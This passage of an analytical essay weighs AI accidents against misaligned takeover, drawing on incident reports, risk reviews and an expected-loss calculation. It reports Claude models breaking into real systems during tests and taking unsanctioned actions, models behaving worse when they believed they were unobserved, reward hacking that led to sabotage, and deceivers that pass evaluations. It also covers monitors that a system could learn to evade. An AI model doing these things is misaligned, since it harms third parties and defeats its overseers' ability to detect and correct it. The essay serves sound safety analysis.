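It can also be hard to tell a mistake from misalignment. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been set up to believe they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one critic of the company objected to, among other things, a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals.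 Anthropic later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Both explanations can be true. A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The behaviour looks erratic across the 43 runs, because the model usually stayed within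 bounds. But if it overstepped to complete its task, each of the nine runs was also a small case of pursuing a goal too far.

### Preparing society to absorb failures

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", with alignment as only one part. They think resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected part and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, people will have to cope with badly aligned systems, and with criminals who use obedient ones, however well the leading companies align their own.

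They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects treating AI like a separate, highly autonomous species. If they are right, institutions will have time to adapt. But they do not take this for granted, and plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote.

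Resilience can help even when people don't know why a system failed. Paper records help a hospital whether its software crashed, misunderstood an instruction or came under attack. They offer less protection against a capable adversary, because an AI trying to disable the hospital could target the records too. A society able to recover from many accidents might therefore still be unable to withstand a single AI that keeps trying to harm it.

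The lawyer Matthew Butterick, who is suing several AI companies over copyright, thinks the adversarial scenarios distract from policy. He calls them "primarily a vessel for fear" in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) and thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from malignant agency. But a paperclip maximiser has no malice towards people, so it is also a failure of alignment. The scenario also has definite policy implications, including Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed halt, whether or not that proposal is realistic.

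### Why evaluators judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimates the danger from the company's own models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company's argument distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances, such as after certain prompts. The paperclip maximiser would be an extreme case of the pervasive kind.

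Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they do, it judges its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" if the misalignment is context-dependent. Its case against the paperclip scenario therefore depends heavily on the belief that its models are not misaligned in this pervasive way.

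METR's reviewers did not find that belief well supported. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees that the risk was probably low, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

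A year before, Anthropic had considered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, also relying partly on the models' limited capabilities. That argument becomes weaker as models become more capable. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

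Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the danger to grow. Models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to develop severe misalignment that nobody detects. People give more capable models more work, wider access and less supervision. More capable models are also more likely to succeed if they try to escape control or sabotage safety research.

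The essay gives rough estimates of the risk if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI that made AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The figure is 5 per cent for AI that made research ten times as fast, and 25 per cent for AI that could only just fully automate it. These are one author's guesses, which the essay describes as very uncertain. But by these estimates, the risk would rise a hundredfold over a range of capability that Amodei thinks companies have begun to enter.

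Wider access and less supervision also make accidents worse, whatever a model's aims. The other two reasons apply mainly to systems that work against people. If the essay is right about those reasons, the case for addressing misaligned goals first will get stronger as AI improves, even if accidents cause more harm today.

### Comparing expected losses

A simple calculation shows which disagreements affect the choice between the two threat models. Suppose a foundation can pay for one additional research programme, aimed at either takeover or accidents. The number of lives it can expect to save is

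probability of the disaster × lives lost × share of the risk that the programme removes

All the starting figures here are invented. Say that a takeover has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people, and that the programme would remove 1 per cent of that risk. A catastrophic accident has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, but it is an easier problem, so the programme would remove 20 per cent of the risk. The foundation can then expect to save

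0.05 × 8 billion × 0.01 = 4 million lives

by working on takeover, and

0.2 × 10 million × 0.2 = 400,000 lives

by working on accidents. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Work on takeover | Work on accidents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 400,000 | Takeover |
| An accident is certain, not 20% likely | 4 million | 2 million | Takeover |
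| An accident kills 200 million, not 10 million | 4 million | 8 million | Accidents |
| Takeover has a 0.1% chance, not 5% | 80,000 | 400,000 | Accidents |
| The programme removes 0.05% of the takeover risk, not 1% | 200,000 | 400,000 | Accidents |

The ranking in this example would change if one AI accident could kill hundreds of millions of people. It would not change if accidents were just more common than people think, because even if they were certain, they would be only five times as likely as the example assumes. For takeover, the important disagreements are about its probability and how much research helps, since informed people's estimates of both differ enormously.

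Redwood Research's guesses would change the ranking too. At its 0.25 per cent, work on takeover saves 200,000 lives, half as many as work on accidents. At 5 per cent it saves ten times as many lives as work on accidents, and at 25 per cent fifty times as many. The foundation should therefore change its priorities as AI becomes more capable, unless the danger from accidents grows just as fast.

Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent gives takeover far more weight. If the loss were a thousand times as great, work to prevent takeover would save the equivalent of 80 million lives even at a probability of 0.1 per cent, and would still come out ahead. People who dislike conclusions that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses may not accept this, but their objection is to the method rather than to any estimate about AI.

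The calculation also helps explain why Yudkowsky wants a halt. He is very pessimistic about alignment research, so he would expect another research programme to remove almost none of the risk. If a halt removed half of the risk, the same formula would give 200 million lives saved. Amodei would question whether a halt is feasible and point to its downsides, which the formula leaves out.

Diminishing returns can justify splitting the money between the two problems. Suppose each programme on takeover saves half as many lives as the one before: 4 million, 2 million, 1 million, 500,000 and then 250,000. After the first four, a first programme on accidents would save more lives than a fifth on takeover.

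A programme that helps a little with both problems may not be a good compromise. With the starting figures, a programme that achieved the same share of the specialised programmes' effectiveness on each problem would need a share of at least 91 per cent to beat the one on takeover. Measures that address both problems are most attractive when a single action is nearly as effective against each as a specialised programme.

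### Which failures give warning?

Both calculations depend on probabilities that people have to learn from experience, and experience teaches more about erratic systems than about deceptive ones. Suppose a developer thinks that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being erratic, in which case it will fail badly in one task in 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of being a deceiver that behaves perfectly whenever it might be under observation. Otherwise it is sound. The developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no bad failures. An erratic model would manage this with probability

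0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00005

so the developer can practically rule that possibility out. But the deceiver was certain to pass, and the chance that the model is one has risen slightly, from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

A deceiver that sometimes slipped would be easier to catch. If it gave itself away in one test in 10,000, the clean record would reduce the developer's suspicion to about 0.4 per cent. Incoherence helps people in this respect, so developers who make models more consistent may lose some of the slips that would have revealed a bad goal.

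Alignment tests are already harder to interpret because some models can recognise them. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. When researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

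Some accidents also go unnoticed for months, so the contrast between the two kinds of failure is not absolute. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company had missed it in an earlier search of about 141,000 test transcripts because it had overlooked another set that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, without finding another case as serious. According to ai.rud.is, a gap in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also went unnoticed for eleven months.

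Even so, someone who reviewed the records could find the January break-in. A deceptive AI might leave nothing in its records to find until it acted. Erratic failures can also go unnoticed in small samples. If Claude Mythos 5 oversteps in nine runs out of 43, a tester who tried only five runs would miss the problem about three times in ten, but could easily fix that by running more.

This difference affects how long governments can safely wait for evidence. In January, Amodei favoured limited laws first and stricter ones if the evidence grew stronger, an approach that suits dangers that become visible while they are still small. It worked to some extent, because an incident that did little damage persuaded him to call for a slowdown within the year. But the incident served as a warning only because the agents were careless or weak enough for people to discover what they had done. Yudkowsky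 and Soares expect the most dangerous system to give no such warning, and if they are right, a policy that waits for one would come too late.

However, a lack of warning is not evidence of danger. Any well-behaved model might be deceptive, but this does not show how likely deception is. The asymmetry justifies spending more on methods for detecting hidden aims, and keeping a larger safety margin while those methods are poor. Whether it also justifies a halt depends on how likely deceptive systems are, which the tests cannot settle.

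### Measures that help under both models

Limits on what an AI system can do without permission probably give the most protection for the effort. A rule that delays every deletion by 48 hours gives people time to stop an agent whether it has guessed wrongly, as the one at PocketOS did, or is destroying evidence, and they don't have to find out which first. The limits matter most for actions that people cannot reverse. They slow work down, so companies will be tempted to relax them as agents become more reliable, and an agent that is patiently deceiving people could take advantage of that.

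Monitoring also helps with both threats, since the same logs can reveal a confused agent or a hostile one. It works less well against a system that has learned what the monitor looks for. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that companies still have basic improvements to make. Using a different model as the monitor also helps, provided it has different weaknesses. Amodei warns that AI companies share many training methods, which may fail in the same way at the same time.

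Better training objectives would reduce the errors that concern Hägele and colleagues. They might also prevent worse behaviour, because in Anthropic's experiment a model that learned to cheat on coding tests went on to attempt sabotage. Reward hacking is therefore one of the few research topics that both sides have reason to prioritise. By contrast, research that only makes agents stay on task for longer would prevent some accidents but also remove an obstacle to a takeover, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to fund it.

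Backups, manual alternatives and staff who still know how to do the work limit the damage from any failure short of a determined attack on the backups. Slower development gives people time to put these in place and to study models' aims. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could check most of these measures, including agents' permissions, the quality of the monitoring and the training objectives. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators this kind of access. Cotra supports such roles but worries that people are talking about verifying companies' safety claims before agreeing on what would count as evidence for them. An evaluator can confirm today that a company delays irreversible actions or keeps complete logs, but nobody can yet confirm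 in the same way that a model has no hidden goal.
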